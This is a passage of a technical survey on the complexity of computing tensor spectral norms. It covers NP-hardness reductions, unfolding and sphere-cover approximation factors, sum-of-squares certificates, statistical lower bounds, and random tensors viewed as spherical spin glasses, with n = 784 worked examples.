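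Narayanan proves the conjecture for every order from four upwards, using a randomized reduction. The reduction makes the colouring tensor one slice of an order-four tensor that does have a hyperdeterminant. For the four-vertex graph, 36 slices are enough, and the other 35 contain random integers from a large range. If the colouring tensor is degenerate, the hyperdeterminant is zero whatever the other slices contain. If it isn't, the hyperdeterminant is a nonzero polynomial in the random entries, so it is rarely zero. Testing the hyperdeterminant for zero therefore shows, with high probability, whether the graph has a proper three-colouring.

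The extra slices raise the order by one, so the argument does not cover order three. Narayanan names order three as the obvious next question, and in April 2026 Majumdar still recorded hardness only for order four and above. According to Majumdar, the remaining obstacle is removing randomness, because a deterministic reduction would have to find entries at which a certain polynomial is not zero.

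Majumdar incorrectly states that hyperdeterminants exist only in the *boundary* formats, where the largest dimension equals the sum of the other two minus 1. Cayley's 2 × 2 × 2 hyperdeterminant is a counterexample, since 2 is less than 2 + 2 − 1. Majumdar also hopes to transfer ∃ℝ-hardness from real degeneracy to the hyperdeterminant, but the hyperdeterminant detects complex degeneracy, and the two can differ. For example, the 52 × 9 × 9 colouring tensor is degenerate over the complex numbers but not over the reals, where the only cube root of 1 is 1 itself, so all four vertices would have the same colour.

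The difference probably matters for complexity as well. Testing whether a hyperdeterminant is zero belongs to ∃ℂ, the complex counterpart of ∃ℝ. *The Complexity of Tensor Rank* cites a theorem of Koiran that places ∃ℂ in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, not far above NP, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a proof that hyperdeterminants are ∃ℝ-hard would place all of ∃ℝ in the second level too, far below its best known upper bound. NP-hardness at order three, which Hillar and Lim conjectured, would have no such consequence.

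## An arbitrary tensor: how close a fast bound can come

The hardness proofs so far rule out exact and extremely accurate answers. A much looser guarantee may be enough, such as a bound that is never more than twice the true norm, but no known polynomial-time algorithm achieves even that for every tensor. At order three, with n values per index, the unfolding bound can be too high by a factor of nearly √n, and the best polynomial-time methods improve on √n only by a logarithmic factor. For n = 784, the number of pixels in a 28 × 28 image, √n is 28.

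### The unfolding bound is within √n

Let A be an n × n × n tensor with spectral norm σ. Flatten it into an n × n² matrix, and let s be the largest singular value of that matrix. We already know that σ is at most s. To see how far apart they can be, let u be the matrix's top left singular vector, a unit vector with n entries. The sum of the matrix's rows, weighted by the entries of u, is a vector with n² entries and Euclidean norm s. Arranged as an n × n matrix, these entries form M = A(u, ·, ·).

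The squares of M's entries therefore add up to s². They also add up to the sum of the squares of M's singular values, of which there are only n, so the largest is at least s/√n. If v and w are the matching singular vectors, then A(u, v, w) is at least s/√n, and

s/√n ≤ σ ≤ s.

Two singular value decompositions thus give a certified upper bound and three vectors at which the tensor's value is within a factor √n of that bound. In a bilinear layer with the outputs as rows, M is the symmetric matrix Q_u, and its top eigenvector is an input whose output has length at least s/√n. On a particular layer, the bound and the value attained may be much closer than a factor of √n, and computing both gives their actual ratio.

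When the dimensions differ, the factor is smallest if the rows of M are indexed by the smallest dimension. For a layer with 784 inputs and ten outputs, that means putting the output index in the rows. M then has ten rows and at most ten singular values, so the factor falls to √10, or about 3.2.

With equal dimensions, a cubic with a very simple formula comes close to the worst case. Take

f(x) = 3x₀(x₁² + … + xₘ²),

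with n = m + 1 variables. Its symmetric tensor has a 1 wherever one index is 0 and the other two are equal and nonzero. In the flattened matrix, row 0 has m ones and length √m. The other rows have length √2 and are perpendicular to row 0 and to each other, so s = √m (for m at least 2). The norm is the maximum of 3x₀(1 − x₀²), which is 2/√3, or about 1.155, however large m is. At n = 784 the unfolding bound is 27.98, which is 24 times too high. Because the tensor is symmetric, all three flattenings give the same bound.

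The vectors from the same computation give a value much closer to the norm than the bound is, so nearly all of the error is in the bound. Here u points along x₀, M is the identity on the other variables, and the value is 1, only 13 per cent below the norm.

For a tensor of order d, we fix one vector at a time. Fixing the top left singular vector leaves a tensor of order d − 1 whose squared entries add up to s². Flattening this tensor gives a matrix with n singular values, so the largest is at least s/√n. We fix the top singular vector of this matrix and continue until a matrix remains. Fixing the first vector loses nothing, and each of the d − 2 later steps, including the last one from the matrix's entries to its norm, loses at most a factor of √n. The total loss is therefore at most a factor of n^(d/2 − 1), which is n for order four.

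At order four we could also flatten with two indices on each side. The top singular vectors then have n² entries each, so we can read them as n × n matrices. Each matrix is a sum of at most n rank-one pieces with weights whose squares add up to 1, so the weights add up to at most √n. Expanding both sums gives s ≤ √n × √n × σ, so the factor is again n.

For a single polynomial output, the upper bound is no looser even though all d inputs must be the same vector, by Banach's theorem. The search, however, returns d different vectors. For a cubic, where it returns u, v and w, at least one of the combinations ±u ± v ± w, scaled to unit length, gives at least 2/9 of the value the search found. For a quartic, the corresponding fraction is 3/32.

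### Covering the sphere with directions

In 2010, He, Li and Zhang gave the first polynomial-time algorithm with a guarantee for every tensor, with the factor n^(d/2 − 1). A year later Anthony Man-Cho So improved the factor to order (n/log n)^(d/2 − 1). So's method estimates the norm from the diameter of a convex set. For a bilinear layer, this is the smallest convex set that contains f(x) and −f(x) for every unit input x. Its farthest point from the origin is a longest output, so its diameter is twice the norm. An algorithm from convex geometry estimates the diameter to within a factor of order √(n/log n). For higher orders the method is recursive, and each step estimates the diameter of another convex body, as Ghosh (2025) explains in *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies*. The recursion works, as Hou and So explain, because if we fix one vector and run the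 algorithm on what remains, the value it returns is a norm of the fixed vector.

So's algorithm relies on the ellipsoid method, which *Approximating Tensor Norms via Sphere Covering* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2023) calls computationally impractical. The paper reaches the same factor with a fixed list of directions that does not depend on the tensor.

To see why a list is enough, suppose that the unit vectors u, v and w attain the norm σ of an order-three tensor A. Then A(·, v, w) = σu, so A(z, v, w) = σ(z·u) for any unit vector z, and the matrix A(z, ·, ·) has norm at least σ|z·u|. We don't know u, but if every unit vector has a dot product of at least τ with some z on the list, then computing the matrix norm for each z and keeping the largest gives at least τσ.

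The simplest list consists of the n basis vectors, up to sign. Every unit vector has a coordinate of absolute value at least 1/√n, so τ = 1/√n for this list. The largest norm among a tensor's n slices is therefore within a factor of √n of the tensor's norm.

To improve on this, He and colleagues cut the n coordinates into blocks of length m. Some block contains at least a fraction m/n of u's squared length, so the part of u in that block has length at least √(m/n). If m is about ln n, the number of directions listed for each block can be exponential in m and still polynomial in n, since 3^m is about n^1.1. One of their lists uses every nonzero vector in the block whose entries are −1, 0 or 1, scaled to unit length.

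It remains to check that these vectors come close to every direction in the block. Let x be a unit vector with m entries. Signs and order don't matter, so assume x₁ ≥ x₂ ≥ … ≥ xₘ ≥ 0, and write S_k for the sum of the first k entries. The list vector with ones in the first k places makes a dot product of S_k/√k with x. Let t be the largest of these values, so S_k ≤ t√k for every k. Define y_k = √k − √(k − 1), so that the first k of the y's add up to √k. With xₘ₊₁ = 0,

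|x|² = the sum over k of (x_k − x_{k+1})S_k ≤ t × the sum over k of (x_k − x_{k+1})√k = t(x·y) ≤ t|y|.

Since |x| = 1, t is at least 1/|y|. The squared length of y is 1 + (√2 − 1)² + (√3 − √2)² + …, which is at most (ln m + 5)/4, so it grows slowly with m.

For n = 784 we can use 112 blocks of length 7. Then |y|² is about 1.484, so every direction in a block has a cosine of at least 0.821 with some vector in the list. This makes τ equal to 0.821/√112, or 0.0776, which gives a factor of 12.9. The list has 112 × 2,186 vectors, but z and −z give the same norm, so we need to check only 122,416 matrices of size 784 × 784, which one ordinary machine can do. For any 784 × 784 × 784 tensor, the norm is at most 12.9 times the largest value found, less than half the factor that the unfolding guarantees.

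Because |y| grows slowly, this construction's factor is worse than So's by about √(ln ln n). He et al. recover this loss with a richer list, in which entries can also be powers of a fixed base, with fewer places allowed for the larger powers. This restriction keeps the list from becoming too long, and it does no harm because a unit vector can have only a few large entries. They prove a factor of (1/0.3)√(n/ln n) with about n³ directions. At n = 784 this factor is 36, which is worse than the √n = 28 from the basis vectors, and it falls below √n only when n reaches about 67,000.

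For a tensor of order d, the method runs through the list for each of d − 2 indices, leaving a matrix. At order four and n = 784, this gives a factor of 12.9², or about 166, instead of 784, but requires checking about 15 billion matrices.

Random directions also work. The dot product of a random unit vector with a fixed one is typically about 1/√n, and it exceeds √(log n/n) with a probability that shrinks only polynomially in n. Hou and So use this fact in a randomized algorithm that reaches the same factor and is much easier to implement than So's algorithm.

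No list of directions can do much better. The directions whose dot product with a given z is at least τ cover at most a fraction e^(−nτ²/2) of the sphere, so a list of N vectors can cover the whole sphere only if τ is at most √(2 ln N/n). If N is polynomial in n, the factor is at least of order √(n/log n). Guaranteeing a factor of two at n = 784 would take more than 10⁴² directions.

### Buying accuracy with time

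The same estimate gives a trade-off between time and accuracy. With about e^k directions, up to a polynomial factor, random sampling reaches a τ of order √(k/n), which gives a factor of order √(n/k) for cubics, with a universal constant. Making this factor constant requires k proportional to n, and the running time is then exponential in n.

Sum-of-squares relaxations offer a similar trade-off and give a different kind of upper bound. Take a form h of even degree q, and list all products of q/2 coordinates in a vector X. Many matrices M satisfy h(x) = XᵀMX, because different pairs of entries of X can multiply to the same monomial. For instance, x₁²x₂² is the product of x₁x₂ with itself and also of x₁² with x₂². If x is a unit vector then so is X, so the largest eigenvalue of any such M is an upper bound on h(x). The relaxation finds the M that minimizes this bound.

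For the cubic f = 3x₀(x₁² + … + xₘ²), where the unfolding bound is so poor, the relaxation of degree six applied to f² is exact. Writing r² for x₁² + … + xₘ², we have

(4/3)|x|⁶ − f(x)² = (r² − 2x₀²)² × (4r² + x₀²)/3.

Multiplied out, the right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it proves that |f| never exceeds 2/√3 on the unit sphere.

Bhattiprolu and colleagues determined how well this works in the worst case. They raise a form f of degree d to the power q/d, bound the result with the degree-q relaxation, and take the corresponding root. For any f, the bound is within a factor of order (n/q)^(d/2 − 1) of the norm, and computing it takes time n^O(q). For quartics, the factor is of order n/q. Taking q near √n gives a factor of about √n in time n^O(√n), which is less than exponential but far from practical. They also give an algorithm that finds an input where f comes within the same factor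 of the norm. It computes top eigenvectors of n^O(q) matrices of size n × n, without solving the relaxation.

The factor improves for special tensors. If all the coefficients of f are nonnegative, it falls to order (n/q)^(d/4 − 1/2), which is order n^(1/4) for a cubic at fixed q. If f has only m monomials, the factor is of order √(m/q).

The general result is no better than covering at finding large outputs. Trying e^k random directions for each of d − 2 indices gives an approximation factor of order (n/k)^(d/2 − 1) in time e^O(dk), up to a polynomial factor in the time. With k = q log n, the time is n^O(q) for fixed d, and the approximation factor is smaller than the general result's by a power of log n. A deterministic cover also gives a valid upper bound, the largest value found divided by τ. That bound is always the same multiple of the value found, whereas the relaxation can be exact,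 as it is for the cubic above. But at n = 784, even the smallest relaxation for a cubic has a matrix with about 81 million rows.

*New SDP Roundings and Certifiable Approximation for Cubic Optimization* (Hsieh, Kothari and colleagues, 2023) shrinks the relaxation for cubics and gives a certified bound within a factor of order √(n/k), in time 2^O(k) times a polynomial in n. With k = log n, the running time is polynomial and the factor matches So's. The analysis of the full relaxation uses only one inequality for each direction on a list of about 2^O(k) directions, so the paper adds these inequalities directly to a small semidefinite program. The list is another sphere cover, with dot products of order √(k/n).

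Jeronimo, Wu and Xu (2026), in *An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere*, recover the trade-off of Bhattiprolu and colleagues with a proof short enough to give here for quartics. They use the dual form of the relaxation, which searches for a *pseudo-expectation*. This is a rule E that assigns a number to every polynomial up to some degree, as if it were averaging over points of the unit sphere. It is linear, gives 1 for the constant 1 and never gives a negative number for a square. The relaxation returns the largest possible value θ of E[f]. Averages over actual points of the sphere are among the allowed rules, so θ is at least the maximum of f. We have to show that θ isn't much larger than the norm.

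Let f(x) = T(x, x, x, x) with T symmetric. If we fix unit vectors u and v in two slots, T(u, v, x, x) is a quadratic form in x, and eigenvalues give its maximum. We choose u and v to maximize E[T(u, v, x, x)^(2k)]. This maximum is at least the average over random pairs, which we can estimate as follows. For a random unit vector u and a fixed unit vector x, the average of (u·x)^(2k) is a number c that doesn't depend on x, and c^(1/k) is of order k/n. The average of (u·x)^(2k−1)u is cx.

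Using the second fact in both slots, the average over u and v of

(u·x)^(2k−1) (v·x)^(2k−1) T(u, v, x, x)

is c²f(x), to which E assigns c²θ. Hölder's inequality holds for pseudo-expectations in the form needed here, and it gives

average of E[T(u, v, x, x)^(2k)] ≥ (c²θ)^(2k)/(c²)^(2k−1) = c²θ^(2k).

Let H be the matrix of the quadratic form for the best pair. The expectation E[(xᵀHx)^(2k)] is at most ‖H‖^(2k), so ‖H‖ is at least c^(1/k)θ, which is of order (k/n)θ. Since ‖H‖ is a value of T on unit vectors, ‖T‖ is at least that large. The relaxation is therefore too high by a factor of at most order n/k.

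### Lower bounds that start from satisfiability

The graph reductions rule out only approximations with tiny errors. In *Hypercontractivity, Sum-of-Squares Proofs, and their Applications*, Barak, Brandão and colleagues (2012) note a result that rules out larger errors for a related quartic problem, the 2-to-4 norm of a matrix. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate this norm within a factor of 1 + 1/n^1.01. At n = 784, that factor still corresponds to an error of only about 0.1 per cent.

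Researchers have needed stronger assumptions to rule out fast approximation within a constant factor. Harrow and Montanaro (2010), in *Testing product states, quantum Merlin-Arthur games and tensor optimisation*, connected the norms of order-three tensors to 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with three literals in each clause. They did this through a quantum protocol in which a verifier receives two unentangled proofs. The verifier's highest possible acceptance probability is a maximum over pairs of unit vectors, and it determines the norm of an order-three tensor.

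For a formula with L clauses, two proofs of about √L qubits each suffice, up to logarithmic factors, to separate satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones by a constant gap in that probability. A state of √L qubits is a vector with 2^√L entries, so n is about 2^√L. A polynomial-time algorithm that approximated norms to within a small enough constant factor would solve 3-SAT in roughly 2^√L time. Under the exponential-time hypothesis, no algorithm is that fast, and constant-factor approximation takes roughly n^(log n) time. Barak and colleagues used the same hypothesis to rule out polynomial-time approximation of the 2-to-4 norm to within a factor that grows with n, though more slowly than any power of n.

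OpenAI's disproof of the hypothesis removes the premise of these conclusions, but the reductions are still correct. A fast constant-factor algorithm for norms would still solve 3-SAT in about 2^√L steps, much faster than is needed to refute the hypothesis. So the lower bound for constant factors also follows from the weaker assumption that 3-SAT takes more than about 2^√L steps. The reductions do not settle whether this assumption is true, and P ≠ NP alone does not imply it.

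### Detecting a hidden signal

A much larger lower bound comes from statistics. *From Reverse Detection–Estimation Gaps to Computational Lower Bounds for Norm Approximation* (Tang, Han and Zhang, 2026) shows that a good enough algorithm for approximating the norm would detect a signal that is conjectured to be undetectable in polynomial time. If the conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm has an approximation factor much below n^(d/4 − 1/2), up to logarithms.

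Suppose we receive N random vectors with n entries each. In one case they are pure Gaussian noise. In the other, the noise has a weak non-Gaussian signal added along a hidden direction, whose coordinates have equal absolute values and random signs. Rescaling then makes the variances the same as for pure noise. The signal therefore doesn't show up in the means or variances, but it affects the cumulants of order d, which combine averages of products of up to d coordinates. For order three, the cumulants are the averages of products of three coordinates after we subtract the means.

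The cumulants form a symmetric tensor K of order d. For Gaussian noise, K is zero. With the signal, K is a multiple of a rank-one tensor along the hidden direction and has a known spectral norm s. Applying the same formula to the sample gives an estimate K̂ that, with probability tending to 1, is within some distance r of K in spectral norm. Tang and colleagues take about n^(d−1)/2 samples, which is 307,328 for order three and n = 784. The ratio s/r is then of order n^(d/4 − 1/2) divided by (log n)^(9d/2).

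Suppose a polynomial-time algorithm returns, for every symmetric tensor, an upper bound on its norm that is at most γ times the norm, where γ < s/(4r). We run this algorithm on K̂.

- Without a signal, K̂ has norm at most r, so the algorithm returns at most γr, which is less than s/4.
- With a signal, K̂ has norm at least s − r. Since γ is at least 1, r is less than s/4, so the algorithm returns more than 3s/4.

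Checking whether the answer is above s/2 therefore tells the two cases apart, with an error probability that tends to zero. If no polynomial-time test can do this, then γ can't stay below s/(4r) as n grows. With a different threshold, the same argument applies to algorithms that return lower bounds or whose answers can be too high or too low.

We can estimate K accurately and still be unable to tell whether it is zero. Usually a good estimate makes detection easy, because we can check how large the estimate is. Here the relevant measure of size is the spectral norm of K̂, which we can't compute. A simpler measure, such as the sum of squared entries, doesn't help, because the noise spread over the n^d entries of K̂ outweighs the signal.

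The assumption that no fast test exists is a *low-degree conjecture*. Tang and colleagues prove that polynomials in the data of degree up to a multiple of (log n)² can't reliably separate the two cases. They then conjecture that no polynomial-time test for this problem does better than such polynomials. Researchers have used this kind of inference successfully to predict where fast algorithms stop working in many statistical problems, but it isn't valid in general. Noiseless systems of parity equations are an exception, since Gaussian elimination solves them even though low-degree polynomials fail.

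Tang and colleagues list several counterexamples to broad forms of the conjecture. Holmgren and Wein constructed the first in 2020. Buhai and others (2025) and Mao (2026) then refuted stronger versions for quasi-polynomial and polynomial time. Tang and colleagues therefore state their conjecture only for the cumulant problem, where nobody has published a counterexample. An algorithm that beat the n^(d/4 − 1/2) scale by a power of n would be such a counterexample.

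The theorem covers only deterministic algorithms that work for all n and whose approximation factor is easy to compute. The known methods with explicit factors, such as the unfolding and the deterministic covers, satisfy these conditions.

The table below gives the factors at n = 784. The unfolding and covering columns give proved guarantees for tensors whose dimensions all equal 784. The last column shows only the scale, omitting constants and logarithms.

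| Order | Unfolding, n^(d/2 − 1) | Cover with blocks of length 7 | Conditional lower scale, n^(d/4 − 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 784 | 166 | 28 |

For order three, the theorem divides n^(1/4) by (log n)^13.5, and the quotient exceeds 1 only when n has about 135 digits. The bound concerns growth in n and excludes nothing for a tensor with only 784 values per index, so the last column doesn't mean that a factor of 5 is unattainable at that size.

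The conditional lower bound leaves a wide gap, because its exponent is half that of the unfolding factor at every order. Tang and colleagues think their exponent is probably the right one, since algorithms achieve it for tensors with nonnegative entries and for random tensors. For arbitrary signs, however, no published polynomial-time algorithm improves on n^(d/2 − 1) by more than logarithmic factors. *Hardness of Approximation for Polynomial Optimization over Sphere for Linear Programming Relaxation* (Ghosh, 2026), which surveyed the known methods that November, lists nothing better.

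### Linear programs do worse

Ghosh's own theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it applies to a weaker kind of algorithm. A sum-of-squares relaxation requires the rule E to be nonnegative on every square, which takes a semidefinite program. A linear program is cheaper and imposes only a finite list of conditions, such as E[g] ≥ 0 for products g of the factors 1 + xᵢ and 1 − xᵢ. Ghosh allows any list of valid inequalities of degree at most q, up to n^O(q) of them, as long as whoever writes the list does so before seeing the polynomial. For every even d, there are then polynomials on which the linear program's bound is too high by a factor of order

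(n/q)^(d/2 − 1/2)/√(q log n).

The bad polynomials are random harmonic ones, meaning that their second derivatives in the n coordinate directions add up to zero. For such a polynomial P, Ghosh takes an even power P^r of degree q and lets F be its harmonic part of degree q. The rule E[g] is the average over the sphere of g(1 + αF) for a suitable number α. This isn't a true average, because 1 + αF can be negative in places. But F depends on the random choice of P, so it is almost uncorrelated with any inequality g chosen in advance, and α can be fairly large before E violates a condition on the list. F is strongly correlated with P^r, so E[P^r] is far above the true maximum of P^r.

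For fixed q and d = 4, the factor grows like n^1.5, up to logarithms, which is worse than the unfolding's n. Even for d = 2 it grows like √n, although an eigenvalue decomposition solves that case exactly. The theorem therefore reflects the weakness of linear programs more than the difficulty of tensors. Ghosh leaves open whether sum-of-squares relaxations also have lower bounds with exponents near d/2. The known sum-of-squares lower bounds come from random tensors and have exponents near d/4.

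## A random tensor: finding a large output and ruling out a larger one

The hard tensors so far came from graphs, colourings and systems of equations, and somebody designed each of them to be hard. A tensor with no structure might be easier. The simplest such model is a cubic

f(x) = the sum over i, j, k of a[i,j,k] xᵢxⱼxₖ

whose n³ coefficients are independent standard Gaussian numbers (mean 0, variance 1). At any fixed unit vector x, the value f(x) is also a standard Gaussian, because the squares of the products xᵢxⱼxₖ add up to 1. A typical unit input therefore gives an output of about 1 in absolute value, while the best input gives one of order √n. Fast algorithms find an input within 1.5 per cent of that maximum. The best upper bounds that anyone can certify quickly exceed it by a factor that grows with n.

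### The size of the maximum

One step of search from the first basis vector e₁ finds an output of order √n, the same order as the maximum. The part of the gradient at e₁ that is perpendicular to e₁ has n − 1 entries, each a sum of three coefficients, so this part has length about √(3n). Let y be the unit vector in its direction, and let x = cos θ e₁ + sin θ y. Then f(x) is cos²θ sin θ √(3n) plus terms that stay of order 1 as n grows. The largest value of cos²θ sin θ is 2/(3√3), so the maximum of f is at least about (2/3)√n.

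The upper bound uses a net, a finite list of unit vectors such that every unit vector lies within distance 1/6 of one on the list. There is such a net with 13ⁿ members. Let S be the symmetric tensor of f and σ its norm. By Banach's theorem, some unit vector x has |f(x)| = σ. If y is a member of the net within 1/6 of x, then replacing x by y in S(x, x, x) one slot at a time changes the value by at most 3 × σ/6 = σ/2 in total, so |f(y)| is at least σ/2. For each fixed y in the net, f(y) is a standard Gaussian, so |f(y)| exceeds 2.3√n with probability at most 2e^(−2.645n). Since the net has 13ⁿ members, which is about e^(2.565n), the probability that |f(y)| ≤ 2.3√n for every y in the net tends to 1. In that case σ is at most 4.6√n.

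Dartois and McKenna (2026), in *A moment-based approach to the injective norm of random tensors*, replace the net with an average. For a fixed vector a and a random unit vector u, the average of (a·u)^(2k) is exactly |a|^(2k)/c, where

c = n(n + 2)…(n + 2k − 2) / (1 × 3 × … × (2k − 1)).

Applying this to one slot after another shows that, for every n × n × n tensor T, the norm satisfies

‖T‖^(2k) ≤ c³ × the average of T(u, v, w)^(2k) over random unit vectors u, v and w.

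For Gaussian T, the right-hand side averages to c³ × (1 × 3 × … × (2k − 1)). Taking k about 2.9n bounds the average norm by 3.04√n, even when each slot has its own vector. The same bound holds for coefficients that are random signs, or uniform on an interval and scaled to variance 1.

Neither argument gives a practical certificate for a given tensor. Checking 13ⁿ points is infeasible. The moment inequality holds for every tensor and every k, but at k = 1 the upper bound is only the square root of the sum of squared entries, about n^(3/2). At k near 2.9n, the average expands into exponentially many terms.

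### The exact constant

Physicists know this cubic as the pure 3-spin spherical model of a *spin glass*, a magnetic alloy with irregular interactions between its atoms. They use a sphere of radius √n, and their "ground-state energy" is, after rescaling, the maximum of f divided by √n.

Auffinger, Ben Arous and Černý (2010), in *Random Matrices and complexity of Spin Glasses*, found it by counting stationary points. The expected number with value above E√n grows like e^(nΘ(E)). For a cubic and E at least √(8/3), about 1.633,

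Θ(E) = ½ ln 2 − E²/8 − (3/8)E√(E² − 8/3) + ln[(E + √(E² − 8/3))/√(8/3)].

This function decreases and reaches zero at E = 1.657. Above that level the expected number of stationary points is exponentially small, so with high probability there are none, and the maximum is at most about 1.657√n, or 46.4 at n = 784. Auffinger and colleagues proved that the maximum attains the corresponding bound for even degrees of four or more. *Geometry of spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2026) reviews a later calculation of the count's second moment that covers every degree of three or more. The maximum varies between random cubics by only an amount of order 1/√n.

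The same counts explain why search does well. Of the 2ⁿ − 1 complex eigenvectors of the cubic's symmetric tensor, on average only about 2^(n/2) are real, and these are the stationary points of f on the sphere. Nearly all of them are saddles. Auffinger and colleagues prove that, with overwhelming probability, every stationary point with a value noticeably below 1.633√n has a number of upward directions that grows with n. All the local maxima therefore lie between 1.633√n and 1.657√n. There are on the order of e^(0.013n) of them, which is tens of thousands at n = 784, and all their values are within 1.5 per cent of the largest.

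### Walking out from the centre

Saddles can slow a search down, so the absence of low local maxima doesn't by itself give a fast algorithm. *Following the ground-states of full-RSB spherical spin glasses* (Subag, 2018) gives a fast algorithm that starts at the centre of the ball instead of on the sphere. It takes many short steps of equal length, each perpendicular to the current position, so the squared distance from the centre grows by a fixed amount δ per step until it reaches 1. Each step follows the top eigenvector of the matrix of second derivatives, restricted to the directions perpendicular to the current position. The algorithm can move either way along that eigenvector, so it can pick a direction in which the slope is not negative.

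We can work out where the walk ends. At a point of squared length t, the restricted matrix is a random symmetric matrix whose off-diagonal entries have variance 6t, and the top eigenvalue of such a matrix is about 2√(6tn). A step of squared length δ therefore raises f by at least about half of δ times that eigenvalue, or δ√(6tn). Adding up the steps from t = 0 to t = 1 gives

√(6n) × (the integral of √t from 0 to 1) = (2/3)√(6n) = 1.633√n.

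The walk's position depends on the tensor's coefficients, so the matrix at that position is not a fresh random one. But the chance that a random symmetric matrix has no eigenvalue near the expected edge is about e^(−cn²) for some constant c. This is small enough that, with high probability, the matrix at every point of the ball has an eigenvalue near the edge.

At n = 784 the walk reaches about 45.7, while the maximum is 46.4. For a fixed accuracy, its running time is of order n³, the number of coefficients. Subag's 2026 survey cites a proof by Huang and Sellke that the walk's value is the best possible for algorithms whose output depends on the coefficients in a suitably smooth (Lipschitz) way. The proof does not settle whether some other fast algorithm can close the remaining gap of 1.5 per cent.

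### Two arrangements of the same quartic

If we know that a cubic came from the Gaussian distribution, we can estimate its norm quite accurately without any computation. But the estimate is for typical cubics, and the given one may be an exception. A certificate must give a valid upper bound for every tensor, though we may require the bound to be tight only for most random ones.

Unfolding the coefficients gives an n × n² matrix of independent Gaussians. Its largest singular value, about n + √n, is an upper bound on the output. At n = 784 this bound is about 812, more than 17 times the true maximum. Symmetrising the tensor first lowers the bound by a factor of roughly √6, but it still grows in proportion to n.

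Hopkins, Shi and Steurer (2015), in *Tensor principal component analysis via sum-of-squares proofs*, found a certificate of order n^(3/4), up to a logarithmic factor. Let Aᵢ be the slice of coefficients whose first index is i, so that f(x) is the sum of xᵢ(xᵀAᵢx). For a unit vector x, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

f(x)² ≤ the sum over i of (xᵀAᵢx)².

The right-hand side is a quartic with terms a[i,j,k] a[i,l,m] xⱼxₖxₗxₘ. To bound it by an eigenvalue, we write it as XᵀMX, where X lists the n² products of two coordinates of x. We can choose where in M each term goes.

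Putting the term in row (j, k) and column (l, m) gives a matrix with top eigenvalue about n², which gives the unfolding bound again. Hopkins and colleagues put it in row (j, l) and column (k, m) instead. This leaves the polynomial unchanged, but M becomes the sum of the Kronecker products Aᵢ ⊗ Aᵢ, whose entries are all the products of two entries of Aᵢ. Each Aᵢ has norm about 2√n, so each Kronecker product has norm about 4n. Apart from their common mean, these n matrices have random signs and mostly cancel, so the norm of their sum grows like √n × n instead of n × n.

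The mean needs separate treatment, because squares of coefficients cannot cancel. It puts the number n in every position with row (j, j) and column (k, k), and this block alone has eigenvalue n². Its polynomial, however, is the sum of n xⱼ²xₖ² over all j and k, which is n|x|⁴ and equals n on the unit sphere. We can therefore take the block out of the matrix and add n to the bound. What remains has norm at most of order n^(3/2)√(log n), and

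f(x)² ≤ n + O(n^(3/2)√(log n)).

Taking the root gives the bound n^(3/4)(log n)^(1/4). Checking the bound on a particular tensor only requires the norm of one matrix, which has n² rows, or 614,656 at n = 784. This matrix maps an n × n matrix Z to the sum of AᵢZAᵢᵀ, so multiplying by it takes about n⁴ operations. At n = 784, ignoring constants and logarithms, √n, n^(3/4) and n are 28, about 148 and 784.

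### Why degree four stops at n^(3/4)

The Kronecker certificate is a degree-four sum-of-squares proof, and Hopkins and colleagues show that no other degree-four proof gives a much smaller upper bound. They construct a pseudo-expectation E for which E[f] is nearly of order n^(3/4), so the degree-four relaxation cannot give a smaller bound than that.

The third moments are a scaled copy of the tensor, with E[xᵢxⱼxₖ] equal to a small number c times the corresponding (symmetrised) coefficient. The second moments are those of the uniform distribution on the sphere. The squared coefficients add up to about n³, so E[f] is of order cn³, and the question is how large c can be.

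A pseudo-expectation must not give a negative value to any square. Once the third moments are in place, this forces the matrix of fourth moments to be at least nc² times the matrix of the first arrangement. But E[xⱼxₖxₗxₘ] can't depend on the order of its factors, so the same numbers must also appear in the second arrangement, where they form nc² times the Kronecker sum. That matrix has negative eigenvalues of order nc² × n^(3/2). Mixing in the uniform distribution, whose own fourth-moment matrix has eigenvalues of about 2/n² where they are needed, repairs them only if

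c²n^(5/2) is at most of order 1/n².

So c can be of order n^(−9/4), and E[f] is of order n^(3/4). The matrix that gave the upper bound also limits the lower bound, so the two bounds agree up to logarithmic factors.

Raising the degree of the sum-of-squares relaxation improves the certified bound slowly. *Sum-of-Squares Certificates for Maxima of Random Tensors on the Sphere* (Bhattiprolu, Guruswami and Lee, 2016) shows that for a random tensor of order d, the bound from the degree-q relaxation is too high by a factor of about (n/q)^(d/4 − 1/2), up to logarithms. For a cubic, the certified bound is about n^(3/4)/q^(1/4), so halving it takes a degree 16 times as high. The running time is n^O(q). Certifying n^(3/4 − δ) requires a degree of about n^(4δ), so the running time is no longer polynomial for any fixed δ > 0.

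Their proof raises f to a power because each coefficient of the power can go in many more positions of the matrix, and spreading a random coefficient evenly over many positions reduces its variance. Spreading it over all of them fails badly because some arrangements, like the first one above, have enormous eigenvalues, so the proof averages only over a large family of good arrangements.

Bhattiprolu and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound when q equals the tensor's order. A later theorem by Hopkins and others covers much higher degrees, but its dependence on q is somewhat worse. Ghosh cautions that the version for Gaussian coefficients concerns an expectation, which is weaker than a statement about nearly every tensor.

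### A direction hidden in the noise

A statistical problem explains why certification could be so much harder than search. In tensor principal component analysis, which Montanari and Richard introduced in 2014, somebody picks a unit vector v in secret and publishes

T = τ v ⊗ v ⊗ v + A,

where A is Gaussian noise and τ is the strength of the signal. The task is to recover v, or at least to detect that T is not pure noise.

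Suppose a fast certifier returns at most B on nearly every Gaussian tensor. The planted tensor takes the value τ + A(v, v, v) at v, where A(v, v, v) is only a standard Gaussian. A certifier never returns less than the maximum, so it must return more than B when τ is somewhat larger than B. Comparing its output with B therefore detects the signal. A search algorithm gives no such test because it may not find v.

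At n = 784, a signal of strength 100 would be more than twice the maximum of the noise. If the coordinates of v all have the same absolute value, the signal changes each entry of the tensor by 100/784^(3/2), or 0.0046, while the noise in each entry has standard deviation 1.

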